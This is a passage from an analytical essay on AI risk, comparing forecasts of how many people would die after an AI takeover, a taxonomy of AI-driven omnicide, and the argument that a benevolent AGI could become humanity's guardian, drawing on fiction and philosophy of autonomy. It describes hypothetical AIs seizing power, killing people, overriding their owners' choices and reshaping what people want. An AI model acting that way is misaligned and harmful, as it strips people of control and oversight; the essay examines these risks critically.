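or roughly a 70% chance that people survive for this reason. He then allows for the possibility that the AIs care a lot, or don't want rapid expansion, and arrives at a 15% chance of extinction from industry. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5% for deaths during the takeover itself. The total is 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

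0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

He defines death broadly, to include an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent so that they approve of it, and copying someone's mind into a computer if the person would object on reflection. Someone with a narrower definition might accept all of his reasoning and get a lower figure.

Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. Levin's overall forecast, which includes the possibility that AI doesn't take over, is a 29% chance that people die out or that only a tiny number survive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Greenblatt's 25% applies only if AI takes over, so it isn't directly comparable with Levin's 29%.

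The two forecasts can be put on the same footing with some arithmetic. If Levin's first two outcomes are the ones in which AI takes over, the chance of a takeover is 29% + 8% = 37%. If the middle outcome kills half of humanity on average, the expected share of deaths after a takeover is

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89,

which matches Levin's figure. The chance of extinction or a tiny remnant is then 0.29/0.37, or about 78%.

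| If AI takes over | Greenblatt | Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of people killed | About 50% | About 89% |
| Chance of extinction | About 25% | About 78%, including a tiny captive remnant |

Greenblatt and Levin differ mainly on whether AIs might kill billions of people and leave the rest. Greenblatt takes this possibility seriously. Levin thinks it is very unlikely, because people would fight back rather than wait while the oceans boiled. Either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Levin also expects the collapse to be sudden once it began, because hospitals keep deaths down in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it is defeated.

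Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and among those that kill at least one person, about half kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills around half the passengers. But nobody chooses how many people survive a crash, whereas an AI that wanted to avoid unnecessary killing could aim for an outcome between killing nobody and killing everyone. Greenblatt notes that sparing people might also help it keep human allies for a while.

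Levin's argument about resistance also depends on how strong people still are. If they can threaten the machine, it has a reason to kill them. If the takeover has left them helpless, as Christiano expects with a very powerful AI, their resistance barely hinders it, so it has little reason to kill them. Greenblatt similarly says that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people in taking over.

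They also expect different kinds of AI. Greenblatt mostly assumes that an AI would weigh sparing people against its other aims, although he allows for mistakes. Levin expects many rogue AIs to be irrational. Current models that defy people have often slipped into a delusional or deliberately malicious persona. A much more capable system that did the same might kill everyone, even if this greatly harmed its own interests and sparing people would have taken only billionths of the universe's resources.

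Both say that their disagreement shouldn't change what most people do about AI. Christiano similarly considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

### Other routes to extinction

AI might also kill people in ways other than using up what they need. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill. It defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all human beings, which is somewhat broader than extinction.

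| Who intends to kill | Their example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | An economy run by machines stops growing food |
| States | Automated defences escalate a conflict into world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments |
| Individuals | A small group wants humanity dead and uses AI to help |
| AI systems | AIs win a war and later dispose of the survivors |

The five classes cover every case, because either somebody intends to kill or nobody does. When a scenario fits more than one class, Critch and Tsimerman put it in the first one that fits. They offer stories to show that each class is possible, but don't estimate how likely each class is.

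Resource conversion appears in two of the stories. In the one where nobody intends to kill, robots gain legal rights and do nearly all the work, and people lose their economic and political influence. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they no longer have the votes or the money to stop it, and most starve. In the story about AI systems, two AIs seize power, and many survivors of the war live pleasantly under their rule. But once the machines have built an economy that doesn't need people, they harvest the living world, including people, for fuel and building materials.

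The paperclip maximiser doesn't fit neatly into one class. If it overheats the planet without trying to kill anyone, nobody intended the deaths, but if it kills people because they might switch it off, the machine intended them. The first story also shows that resource conversion doesn't require a takeover, since people have already given away most of their power by the time the food runs out.

States, institutions and individuals could cause a catastrophe even with AI systems that had exactly the goals their users intended. If those users wanted to kill people, better alignment would only make the systems more reliable at helping them. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for human control offers little reassurance about states, because they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis.

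## The argument that AGI would plan human lives

The second warning, unlike the first, assumes that the machine cares about people. It keeps them alive, healthy and safe, but takes over decisions that they used to make for themselves.

### What would make planning total

Following somebody else's plan is normal. A hospital patient eats when the kitchen serves dinner and sleeps when the nurse turns off the lights, and nobody thinks that she has lost control of her life. Planning is *total* when it meets three conditions:

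- It covers every important area of life, including work, money, health, love and politics.
- People can't refuse it, and nobody can refuse it on their behalf.
- It settles ends as well as means, so it decides what a person's life should aim at as well as how to get there.

A navigation app fails all three because it deals only with routes, the driver can ignore it, and she tells it where she wants to go. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes a machine that goes further, a self-driving car containing an AGI whose purpose is to prevent harm to its passengers and everyone else on the road. On a rainy Sunday night, the car refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party. She chose the destination, but the car decided that safety matters more than the party, which is a decision about ends. However, that decision covers only one part of her life, and she could still walk.

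A court-appointed guardian comes closer to total planning. In an American *conservatorship*, a judge finds a person incapable of managing her affairs and gives somebody else the power to decide for her. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. According to Krook, her father controlled her money, her work, her daily schedule, and whether she could marry or have children. This was close to total planning for her, since she couldn't refuse it and her guardian judged what was good for her. But her fans could campaign for her release and a judge could grant it, which is why the second condition mentions other people.

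A planned economy, in which a central authority decides what factories produce, only partly meets the conditions. Shoppers can't refuse the plan, because the shops stock nothing else. But the planners may leave friendships and marriages alone, and they may let shoppers set the goals by producing whatever people want to buy. The planners set the goals themselves when they decide, for example, that the country needs tanks more than shoes.

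The life of the woman who wanted to build boats meets all three conditions. The system had chosen her job, home and husband, and no office could overrule it. It also gave more weight to the regret it predicted for her than to her own wish.

### From Forster to algocracy

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people who live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine provides food, music and medicine at the touch of a button. The Machine also assigns their rooms. Vashti, a lecturer, sometimes asks for euthanasia after an unsuccessful lecture, but the Machine refuses because deaths may not outnumber births. Forster showed that a machine could plan every part of people's lives without anyone ruling through it or intending it to rule. People wanted comfort, each engineer mastered only a part of the system, and eventually nobody on Earth understood the whole.

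Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) gave the planner a benevolent goal and the power to impose it. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They tell Underhill, who sells a rival make of robot, that he has no choice but to give up his business, because people no longer need to look after themselves. They also consider driving too dangerous for humans. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, they operate on the brains of people frustrated by these restrictions, to remove the impulse to rebel. The humanoids harm people because their goal includes safety and happiness but leaves out freedom.

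In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the planners are gentler and much better hidden. Machines run the world's economy and may not let humanity come to harm. They remove their opponents from influential positions, but a man who loses his factory gets another job. They won't explain themselves, because the explanation would make people unhappy. The robot expert Susan Calvin realises that the Machines are choosing humanity's goals as well as managing its economy. She says people might be better off as farmers or in a caste society, and that only the Machines know what would be best.

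Her companion objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, war and economic forces it didn't understand. This is a serious defence of total planning, but it treats two kinds of dependence as the same. People could make themselves less dependent on the climate by digging wells and storing grain. The Machines, however, have people who work against them transferred elsewhere, and Calvin herself says that nobody can stop the Machines.

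Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* (2016) presented this idea, previously found in fiction, as a forecast. He suggested that people would willingly hand authority to algorithms because the algorithms would know them better than they knew themselves.

In the same year, the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy*, an article about decisions that governments already leave to computers. Danaher uses *algocracy* to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He says explicitly that he doesn't mean computers seizing power. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so books may sit next to saucepans. This is efficient, but the workers can't find anything unless the algorithm plots a route for them.

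Danaher worries that something similar could happen in courts and tax offices. He argues that legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding. He concludes that this reliance threatens the legitimacy of even good decisions.

Keeping a human in charge may not solve this. A tax office could let an algorithm select people for audit and leave officials free to reject its choices. But if the reasons for a choice are too complex for an official to understand, she is in a poor position to overrule it. Danaher's addition to the argument is that people can lose the power to refuse even if one of them still signs every decision. He doubts that people should simply resist such a system, though, because it might catch more tax evaders and treat minorities more fairly than a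 biased official does.

### Krook's four premises

Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, extends these worries from public decisions to the whole of life. His argument rests on four assumptions:

1. People have free will and autonomy, and losing their autonomy is an existential threat for which no reward can compensate.
2. AI is improving exponentially and will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
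3. People will give AI more and more of their decisions, until it becomes illogical to decide for themselves because the results would be worse.
4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will prefer their judgement and resist human decision-making.

For the first premise, Krook recalls that American slave owners defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy. He answers that people in captivity can't be truly happy, which leaves open whether true happiness could compensate for lost autonomy.

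His evidence for the second premise includes scores on the US medical licensing exam, where GPT-3 got 50% and GPT-4 got 90%. He also cites a 2025 estimate that the length of the tasks AI can perform doubles every seven months. The pace has since quickened, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The premise looks stronger now than when Krook wrote, at least for the kinds of task that such tests include. But a woman deciding whether to leave her husband has no answer key like the one for a medical exam. A machine could surpass every doctor at diagnosis and still have little idea which choice she would prefer to live with.

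The third premise sits awkwardly with the first. If no reward can make up for losing autonomy, then it isn't illogical to keep making one's own decisions, even when they turn out worse. It looks illogical only to someone who counts the results and leaves autonomy out. So Krook can't be predicting what fully reasonable people would do, if his own first premise is right. He has to predict that people will undervalue their autonomy, and he does give reasons why they might, such as being too tired or overwhelmed to decide. (Whether delegation would really go so far depends on how people and institutions behave.)

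The fourth premise explains why the arrangement would last. If it holds, a man who regretted letting an AI choose his job couldn't choose another one freely, because employers wouldn't consider him for a job the AI had advised against. Krook also expects people to lose the skills they stop using, so even those allowed to decide might no longer know how.

### The comparison with conservatorship

Krook compares the result to a conservatorship over the whole human race. An AGI would make decisions faster and more rationally than people can, and in their interests, as a good guardian does. In his view, Britney Spears's case shows how disempowering this feels, even when a guardian makes every decision for the person's own good. He adds that the AGI would be entirely justified in taking over, since people would make worse decisions.

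That last step doesn't follow from how conservatorships work. A judge asks whether a person is incapable of managing her own affairs, not whether somebody else could manage them better, and courts usually treat a guardian as a last resort. Almost everyone's savings would grow faster if a professional invested them, but this is no reason to take the savings away. An AGI could outperform everybody at everything without making anybody incapable in the court's sense. Justifying a guardian for all of humanity would require a standard under which people lose control of their affairs whenever somebody else could manage them better, and under that standard no ordinary adult could be sure of keeping control even today.

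In another way, the comparison makes Krook's scenario look worse than he says. Spears eventually regained her freedom because the people around her were still free, including a judge she could speak to. If everyone had the same guardian and the judges took its advice, no independent person would be left to hear the appeal.

Krook insists that his scenario isn't an alignment problem, because the AGI he imagines acts in humanity's best interests and may be perfectly aligned with human values. Engineers could try to fix bad goals, but in Krook's scenario better goals make the problem worse, because people have more reason to follow a machine that acts in their best interests.

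But if people value their autonomy as highly as Krook's first premise says they should, a machine that shared all their values would value it too. It would refuse to act as their guardian, or at least keep giving decisions back. That leaves him two ways to defend the scenario. Perhaps the AGI is benevolent in a narrower sense, and aims to make people healthy, rich and safe but gives little weight to whether they choose their own lives. That would be an alignment problem after all, unless its developers had wanted such a machine. Or perhaps the AGI is fully benevolent and only gives advice, but people and their institutions turn the advice into orders, which could happen without any flaw in the AGI's goals.

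Krook recommends caution about letting AGI make fundamental life decisions, and he recommends research into ways for people and machines to work together. He doesn't call for a ban on AGI.

### Four versions of the planner

Those two defences describe different planners, and there are at least two more. They differ in who holds control, so they require different assumptions about the AI's goals.

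| Version | Who holds control | What the AI's goals are |
|---|---|---|
| A guardian that imposes its plan | The machine | People's welfare, with little weight on their choices |
| An adviser that people always follow | People, who never use it | People's welfare, possibly including their autonomy |
| Institutions run by machines | Nobody in particular | Many narrow aims, such as avoiding bad loans |
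| Human rulers who plan through AI | The rulers | Whatever the rulers intend |

The *guardian* is the planner in "With Folded Hands". It has to overcome people who object, so this version of the argument depends on a takeover, as most versions of the extinction argument do. Anyone who doubts that an AGI could overpower humanity has the same reason to doubt that it could become humanity's guardian.

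The *adviser* doesn't need to overpower anyone, but its planning isn't total as long as people can stop listening to it. A diner who has ordered whatever the waiter recommends every evening for twenty years can still order something else. The adviser's planning becomes total only if something else takes away people's power to refuse, such as the loss of skills or the pressure from institutions that Krook describes.

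The third version of the argument doesn't require a machine to plan anyone's life. A bank's system predicts which loans will fail, and an employer's system predicts which applicants will resign. Neither system is designed to decide whether a woman should build boats, but together they can prevent her from doing it. She can ignore the predictions, but that makes no difference because the bank and the employer follow them. This version is closest to what worries Danaher. It also doesn't require a benevolent system, since one designed only to avoid bad loans is enough.

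The *rulers* could be a government or a company. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, includes this possibility under the loss of human agency and autonomy. The study quotes an anonymous expert who imagines people delegating decisions to the same AI tools, all owned by the top two AI companies. In this scenario, people become worse at thinking critically, and the owners gain influence over them. The owner of an AI adviser can therefore use it to rule people by changing its advice, even if they keep using it in the same way.

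Danaher considers the objection that the real threat comes from the elite of programmers and managers behind every algorithm. He replies that such systems may become too complex even for the elite to understand. Even if the elite did understand them, he asks why that should comfort everyone else, who would still be ruled by a small group whose reasons they couldn't examine. An AI that serves such a group may be perfectly aligned with it and take no account of anyone else's interests.

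So the claim that an AGI with concern for people will run their lives applies only to the guardian and adviser versions. In the other two, people can lose control of their lives whether or not any machine cares about them. Making AI more benevolent would do little to prevent this if a bank or a government did not want a benevolent system.

### Whether a planner could know enough

For about a century, economists have debated whether central planners could make good decisions for a whole society. Ludwig von Mises argued that they couldn't if the state owned all the factories, machines and mines. Nobody would buy or sell these things, so they would have no market prices. Without prices, a planner choosing between steel and copper for a pipe couldn't tell which choice would take more valuable resources away from other uses.

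Oskar Lange accepted that planners need prices but denied that they need a market to set them. A planning board could announce a price, see whether there was a shortage or a surplus, and adjust. Suppose that it starts with boots at 20 crowns a pair and follows the rule

new price = old price + 0.01 × (pairs people want − pairs factories make).

Suppose also that each extra crown on the price makes people want 20 fewer pairs and factories make 30 more.

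| Price (crowns) | Pairs people want | Pairs factories make | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 24 | 920 | 720 | 200 |
| 26 | 880 | 780 | 100 |
| 27 | 860 | 810 | 50 |

The shortage halves at every step, and the price approaches 28 crowns, where people want 840 pairs and factories make 840. The board did not need to know why anybody wanted boots. Lange proposed this procedure long before anyone could have run an economy on a computer, but it is an algorithm, as *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) points out.

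Friedrich Hayek thought this missed the main difficulty. The board in the example can see how many pairs are missing, but not that people in one village want waterproof boots because a footpath has flooded. The village shopkeeper knows that. A cobbler may be able to tell by feel that a batch of leather will crack, but be unable to explain how. Hayek held that such knowledge is scattered among millions of people, depends on local circumstances and is often impossible to put into words. Planners can't put it into their equations until somebody has discovered it.

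Planners therefore face two problems. The first is to compute the best plan from complete information about what people want and what factories can make. The second is to get that information. Faster computers directly help only with the first.

*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) claims that even opponents of planning now accept that computation shouldn't be an obstacle. It proposes planning directly in quantities, such as kilos of rice and hours of electricity, and forecasting demand with machine learning. But it expects the forecasts to work to the extent that consumption changes slowly. This is reasonable for rice but less so for new products, because past purchases couldn't have shown how many people would want a smartphone before anyone had made one.

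Work from 2026 hasn't removed this difficulty. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* still treats novelty as part of the dispute. It also reports that Bowles, Kirman and Sethi interpret Hayek's market as an algorithm, not as a proof that governments should leave markets alone. In their view, how well the market handles information depends on institutions, competition and the type of knowledge involved. If so, a different algorithm might handle some types of knowledge better, and Hayek's argument doesn't show that machine planning must fail.

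*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) states Mises's problem precisely, as the question of whether any allocation in a given economy achieves a given objective. But like Mises and Hayek, it deals only with human policymakers, and it deliberately excludes a planner without human limits, such as a deity. A result about human planners might not apply to an AGI, but an AGI would not be all-knowing, so it would still have to find out what people know and want.

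AI could help with that too. Someone who buys boots might tell an AI assistant that they are for a trip she is dreading, which the sale alone would not show. An assistant that talked to everyone every day would learn far more than Lange's board could from shortages. This weakens Hayek's objection considerably where people know what they want and can describe it.

But people often find out what they want only by trying it. Suppose a system stops anyone from building a boat if it predicts at least a 60% chance that they will regret it, but only 30% of the people it stops would have regretted it. The system will never find this out from them, because none of them builds a boat. The more completely it enforces its predictions, the less it learns about whether they were right. A benevolent planner that understood this would have a reason to let people try things it advised against, and its planning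 would then no longer be total.

Hayek's argument casts doubt on Krook's third premise, since an AGI can't reliably make better decisions for people without knowing what would be better for them. But it doesn't show that total planning is impossible, because a planner could impose a bad plan without that knowledge. In *The Machine Stops*, for example, all beds in the world are the same size, although Vashti would prefer a smaller one.

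### When the planner shapes what people want

So far, the planner's problem has been to discover what people want. It could also change what they want to suit its plan. Suppose that it tries to minimise the gap

*d* = |*w* − *x*|,

where *w* is how many hours a week a man wants to spend outdoors and *x* is how many he gets. If he wants ten and gets two, then *d* is 8. The planner can reduce it to zero by giving him eight more hours, or by bringing him to want only two. If the planner's only goal is a small gap, the two methods are equally good, and it will choose whichever is easier.

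Forster described how this could happen without anyone intending to manipulate people. As his Machine decays, the bathwater begins to stink and strange sighs spoil the music. People complain bitterly at first, then get used to it, and Vashti comes to accept the sighs as part of the melody. Anyone who judged the Machine by the number of complaints would conclude that the repairs were working. The humanoids also end complaints, but they do it by surgically removing people's impulse to rebel.

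Influence alone can't make this wrong, since parents shape their children's tastes, and a good teacher may leave a pupil with a love of chemistry that he would never have developed by himself. It is hard to say which of a person's preferences the planner should serve. If it serves only those he had before it influenced him, it can never help him learn to like anything new, but if it serves those he has afterwards, it can justify any change that leaves him content. It could ask him in advance whether he wants to be changed, but by then it may have spent years influencing his answer.

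People can sometimes detect such influence by comparing themselves with others who have escaped it. Somebody who grew up in a strict sect may begin to doubt it after meeting people who left. If AGI planned everyone's life, there might be no such people to meet. Vashti believes that nobody can live on the Earth's surface, and the lecturers she listens to have given her no reason to doubt it. Her son Kuno learned otherwise only because he left the Machine without permission and saw somebody living on the surface.

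## Whether following a better planner destroys autonomy

Vashti, the lecturer in Forster's story, has clearly lost control of her life, but a driver can let an app choose her route without losing control of hers. Philosophers disagree about where between these cases taking a machine's advice becomes a loss of autonomy, because they understand autonomy differently.

### Four accounts of autonomy

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. Course notes from Pomona College explain his terms. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting a particular first-order desire to move her to act is a *second-order volition*. An addict who hates his addiction takes the drug against his will, but one who is delighted with his condition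 takes it "freely and of his own free will", even though he couldn't have stopped himself. Frankfurt was describing freedom of the will, but later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. Krook also draws on it when he writes that second-order desires, not just impulses, drive an autonomous person.

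Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people need three things to be autonomous: the mental capacity to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To illustrate the need for options, he imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but none of his choices affects the course of his life.

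Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), asks whether anyone has unchecked power to interfere in a person's choices. A slave whose kind master never gives him an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow and nobody would stop him. A judge also interferes in people's lives, but the law limits what she can do and people can appeal. Pettit's account is about freedom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes from autonomy. Freedom concerns whether people can act on their desires, while autonomy concerns whether the desires are their own. But someone under another's unchecked power hardly directs her life without external control, so Pettit's question matters for autonomy too.

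John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that making choices is valuable in itself. He thought that people develop their judgement only by using it, and that someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Krook quotes his comparison of human nature to "a tree, which requires to grow and develop itself on all sides". Mill also imagined automatons that could build houses, fight battles and try court cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange human beings for them.

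### Five planners

Suppose that Marta, a 34-year-old nurse, is thinking of opening a bakery. An AI system that knows her well, and is usually right, thinks she should stay in nursing. It could be any of five planners:

- The *adviser* tells her what it thinks and why. She can ignore it, and sometimes does.
- The *oracle* is the same system, but she always does what it recommends.
- The *gatekeeper* also decides which jobs, loans and premises are available to her.
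- The *persuader* changes what she wants without her noticing.
- The *guardian* makes the decision, and she can't refuse.

Each of the last four is the adviser with one feature changed. The table shows whether Marta loses autonomy on each account.

| Planner | Frankfurt | Raz | Pettit | Mill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | No | No | No | No |
| Oracle | Not if she wants to be guided | Only if she stops being able to choose, or just drifts | No | Yes, if she stops thinking for herself |
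| Gatekeeper | Not if she endorses what she does | Yes, if too little is left to choose from | Yes, if nobody can check it | To the extent that she has less to choose |
| Persuader | Not if it also wins over her second-order desires | Yes | Yes, if nobody can check it | Yes |
| Guardian | Not if she wants what it decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody has much reason to object to the adviser. It may even add to Marta's autonomy, for instance by telling her about a part-time baking course she hadn't heard of.

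The oracle has no more power than the adviser, so Pettit would find no fault with it. Mill would say that Marta uses her judgement if she reads the reasons, argues with them and is persuaded every time, but not if she just taps "accept". In his view, just tapping "accept" makes her a lesser person even if every result is good. Frankfurt would distinguish a Marta who has decided that she wants to be the kind of person who follows good advice from one who has never cared which of her desires moves her. He calls the second kind of creature a *wanton* and denies that it has free will.

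Marta's dependence could also be partial. She might obey the oracle about money but never consult it about love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one area, as addicted smokers do with smoking.

If the gatekeeper leaves Marta 40 jobs, all of them on hospital wards, she has less control over the course of her life than if it leaves her four, one of them in a bakery. Raz would therefore look at the variety of the options as well as their number. Pettit would object even before the gatekeeper removed any. If it leaves every option open this year but could remove any of them next year, and nobody could stop it, Marta already depends on its goodwill. Frankfurt's account gives her the least protection, because if she loves nursing and wants that love to guide her, she nurses of her own free will, however many options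 the gatekeeper has removed.

One objection is that she might love nursing only because she has never seen anything else. This worry is about where her desires came from, and the case of the persuader raises it more directly. A philosophy lecture from MIT applies Frankfurt's test to hypnosis. A person isn't acting freely when she acts on a desire that a hypnotist implanted and she doesn't want to have, but she is if she paid the hypnotist to make her stop wanting cigarettes. The persuader can pass this test by changing a person's second-order desires too, so that she is glad to have the desires it gave her.

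People can do the same to each other without hypnosis. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman whose society has taught her that women should be subordinate to men. On reflection, she judges that she leads a good life and approves of her submissiveness. One might require her to examine the higher values behind these judgments too, but she would need still higher values to do so, and so on without end. Frankfurt later tried to stop the regress by appealing to a person's satisfaction with her motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". That makes the problem worse here, because a skilful persuader would produce exactly this absence of resistance. Other philosophers add a condition about history, so that a desire counts as a person's own only if she acquired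 it in the right way. This lets Frankfurt's followers condemn the persuader, but they must then say which ways are right, since nobody chooses her first desires.

For Raz, Pettit and Mill, the guardian case is the clearest loss of autonomy. On Frankfurt's account, the loss is again smaller. If the guardian orders Marta to stay in nursing and she wanted to stay anyway, she may be staying of her own free will. If she wanted to leave, the guardian has blocked her action, but her will could still be the one she wants to have. Even a prisoner can have a free will in this sense, so Frankfurt's account seems to address a narrower question than the one opponents of AGI are asking.

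### A guardian that protects freedom

On Pettit's account, even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree if it had unchecked power over them. They would be like a dog whose devoted owner decides when it goes out. People who value freedom would then have a reason not to build such a machine.

The philosopher Morgan Luck disagrees. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, he argues that if the arrival of such a machine were bad, it would not be because people had less freedom, provided that the right kind of agent was in charge. He doesn't claim that its arrival would be good. Such an agent would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere "for the right reasons". Luck compares it with God, who on most traditional accounts could interfere in anything at any time. Believers don't usually feel that this makes them slaves.

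Luck and Pettit seem to disagree about whether power is objectionable in itself or only because its holder might misuse it. Pettit objects to the power itself. Luck has a point that if an agent were certain to use its power only to protect people's freedom, it would be hard to say what they had lost in practice. But this argument depends largely on that certainty. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, consider Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how the machine works, and even more so if they don't. The second judgment, at least, makes sense, because people who couldn't understand the machine would have to take its good intentions on trust and would have no means of removing it if they were wrong. People limit the powers of human rulers, including those they admire, for the same reason.

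### The happy slave

Krook's premise that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy is much stronger than any of these verdicts. He defends it with the case of the "happy slave". The writer George Fitzhugh claimed in 1857 that the enslaved people of the American South were the happiest in the world. A year later, the politician James Henry Hammond called them content and "unaspiring". Defenders of slavery counted food, shelter and education as compensation for lost freedom, and visitors from the North reported that the slaves sang in the fields.

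Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy". Krook adds that captivity distorts people's emotions, as when hostages with Stockholm syndrome grow attached to their captors.

This is a good argument against Fitzhugh. But if slaves were never truly happy, we can't learn from their case whether real happiness would have made up for the loss of autonomy. To test that, we need a case in which somebody loses her autonomy and does become truly happy.

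The argument also relies on features of slavery that Marta's arrangement with the oracle lacks. Slaves hadn't agreed to their position and couldn't leave it, and their owners profited from claiming that they were happy. Marta agreed to follow the oracle and can stop. Her contentment is better evidence of a good life than the singing of a slave, who may be afraid, as long as she knows what the alternatives are and can complain without being punished.

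Philosophers disagree about whether a person is autonomous in an arrangement that she entered voluntarily but can no longer leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that a person under severe constraint isn't autonomous, no matter how freely she chose the situation. Others object that this reserves autonomy for ways of life that the theorist approves of. A nun who takes a vow of obedience after years of thought still seems autonomous. Mill thought the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom once to give up all later use of it. So the happy-slave argument applies to the guardian, and to an oracle that people have become unable to leave, but not to delegation that they can revoke.

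### Whether autonomy has a price

The claim that no reward can compensate also has a strange consequence for risk. Let *L* be how bad it would be for Marta to lose her autonomy permanently, and let *p* be the chance that some choice leads to this. If she weighs risks by multiplying the two, the choice is worthwhile when its benefit *B* satisfies

*B* > *p* × *L*.

If no reward could make up for the loss, *L* is infinite, and *p* × *L* is infinite for every *p* above zero. Marta would have to refuse anything that carried the slightest risk of permanently losing her autonomy. Yet people accept a general anaesthetic for cosmetic surgery, even though it carries a tiny risk of severe brain damage. Somebody who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of the loss for a benefit worth 1 is treating *L* as less than 1,000,000, which may still be enormous but isn't beyond all compensation. Krook could reply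 that people are bad at thinking about tiny risks, or that his claim covers only losses that are certain. The first reply implies that nearly everyone who has elective surgery is making a grave mistake. The second makes the claim much less useful against AGI, since nobody is certain that AGI would end human autonomy.

Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is closer to the needed test than the happy slave example. He imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. They float in a tank, believing they are writing a great novel or making a friend, and come out briefly every two years to choose their next two years of experiences. Nozick expected readers to refuse, because he thought people want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. He thought they also want to be a certain kind of person and to stay in touch with reality.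 He was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them.

The happiness in this case is real, so people who still refuse it must care about something besides how their lives feel, though not necessarily autonomy. A user of the experience machine picks her own programme, whereas someone under the guardian meets real friends and bakes real bread but picks nothing. Nozick also mentions a *result machine*, which is closer to an AI planner but gets much less attention. It would produce in the world any result that a person could have produced, so someone who only wanted contact with reality would not object to it.

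Later studies cast doubt on what the refusals show. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they had been living in the machine all along, and whether they would like to leave. Nearly nine in ten of those told that their real life was in a prison wanted to stay, as did about half of those told that they were really a rich artist in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered to people as much as Nozick thought, far more of them should have left for Monaco. De Brigard suggested that many people prefer whatever life they are used to.

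Dan Weijers reported a second problem in his 2014 paper *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*. Most of his participants refused to connect to the machine, but many gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as a fear that it would break down. When he asked them to decide for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, they split fairly evenly.

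Given these studies, a strong first reaction is poor evidence for a claim as absolute as Krook's. The studies don't show that reality or autonomy is worthless, because a preference for the familiar could also distort answers to the reversed question. A fairer way to learn how people feel about planners would be to tell them that an AI had secretly chosen their career and introduced them to their spouse, then ask whether it should stop. Some would be horrified, but quite a few might want it to continue.

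### The case for accepting a planner

People already let others decide for them. A patient with pneumonia takes an antibiotic she couldn't have chosen herself, a traveller in Japan takes off her shoes because it is the custom, and drivers keep to the side of the road that the law requires. Nobody could work all of this out alone, and someone who tried would have no time left for the decisions she cared about.

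Raz justifies such deference by arguing that an authority is legitimate if people act on their own reasons better by following it than by judging for themselves. A good doctor meets this standard, and a good AI planner might meet it over a much wider range of decisions. But Raz adds the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. This plausibly holds for choosing an antibiotic, but hardly ever for decisions about marriage.

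Choice can also be a burden. For *Tragic Choices* (2009), Botti, Orfali and Iyengar interviewed parents in the United States and France whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who had made the decision themselves, suffered more guilt and doubt afterwards than the French parents, whose doctors had made it for them. Sparing parents that guilt and doubt is a benefit, and it is hard to see what they would gain from the exercise of choice that Mill valued.

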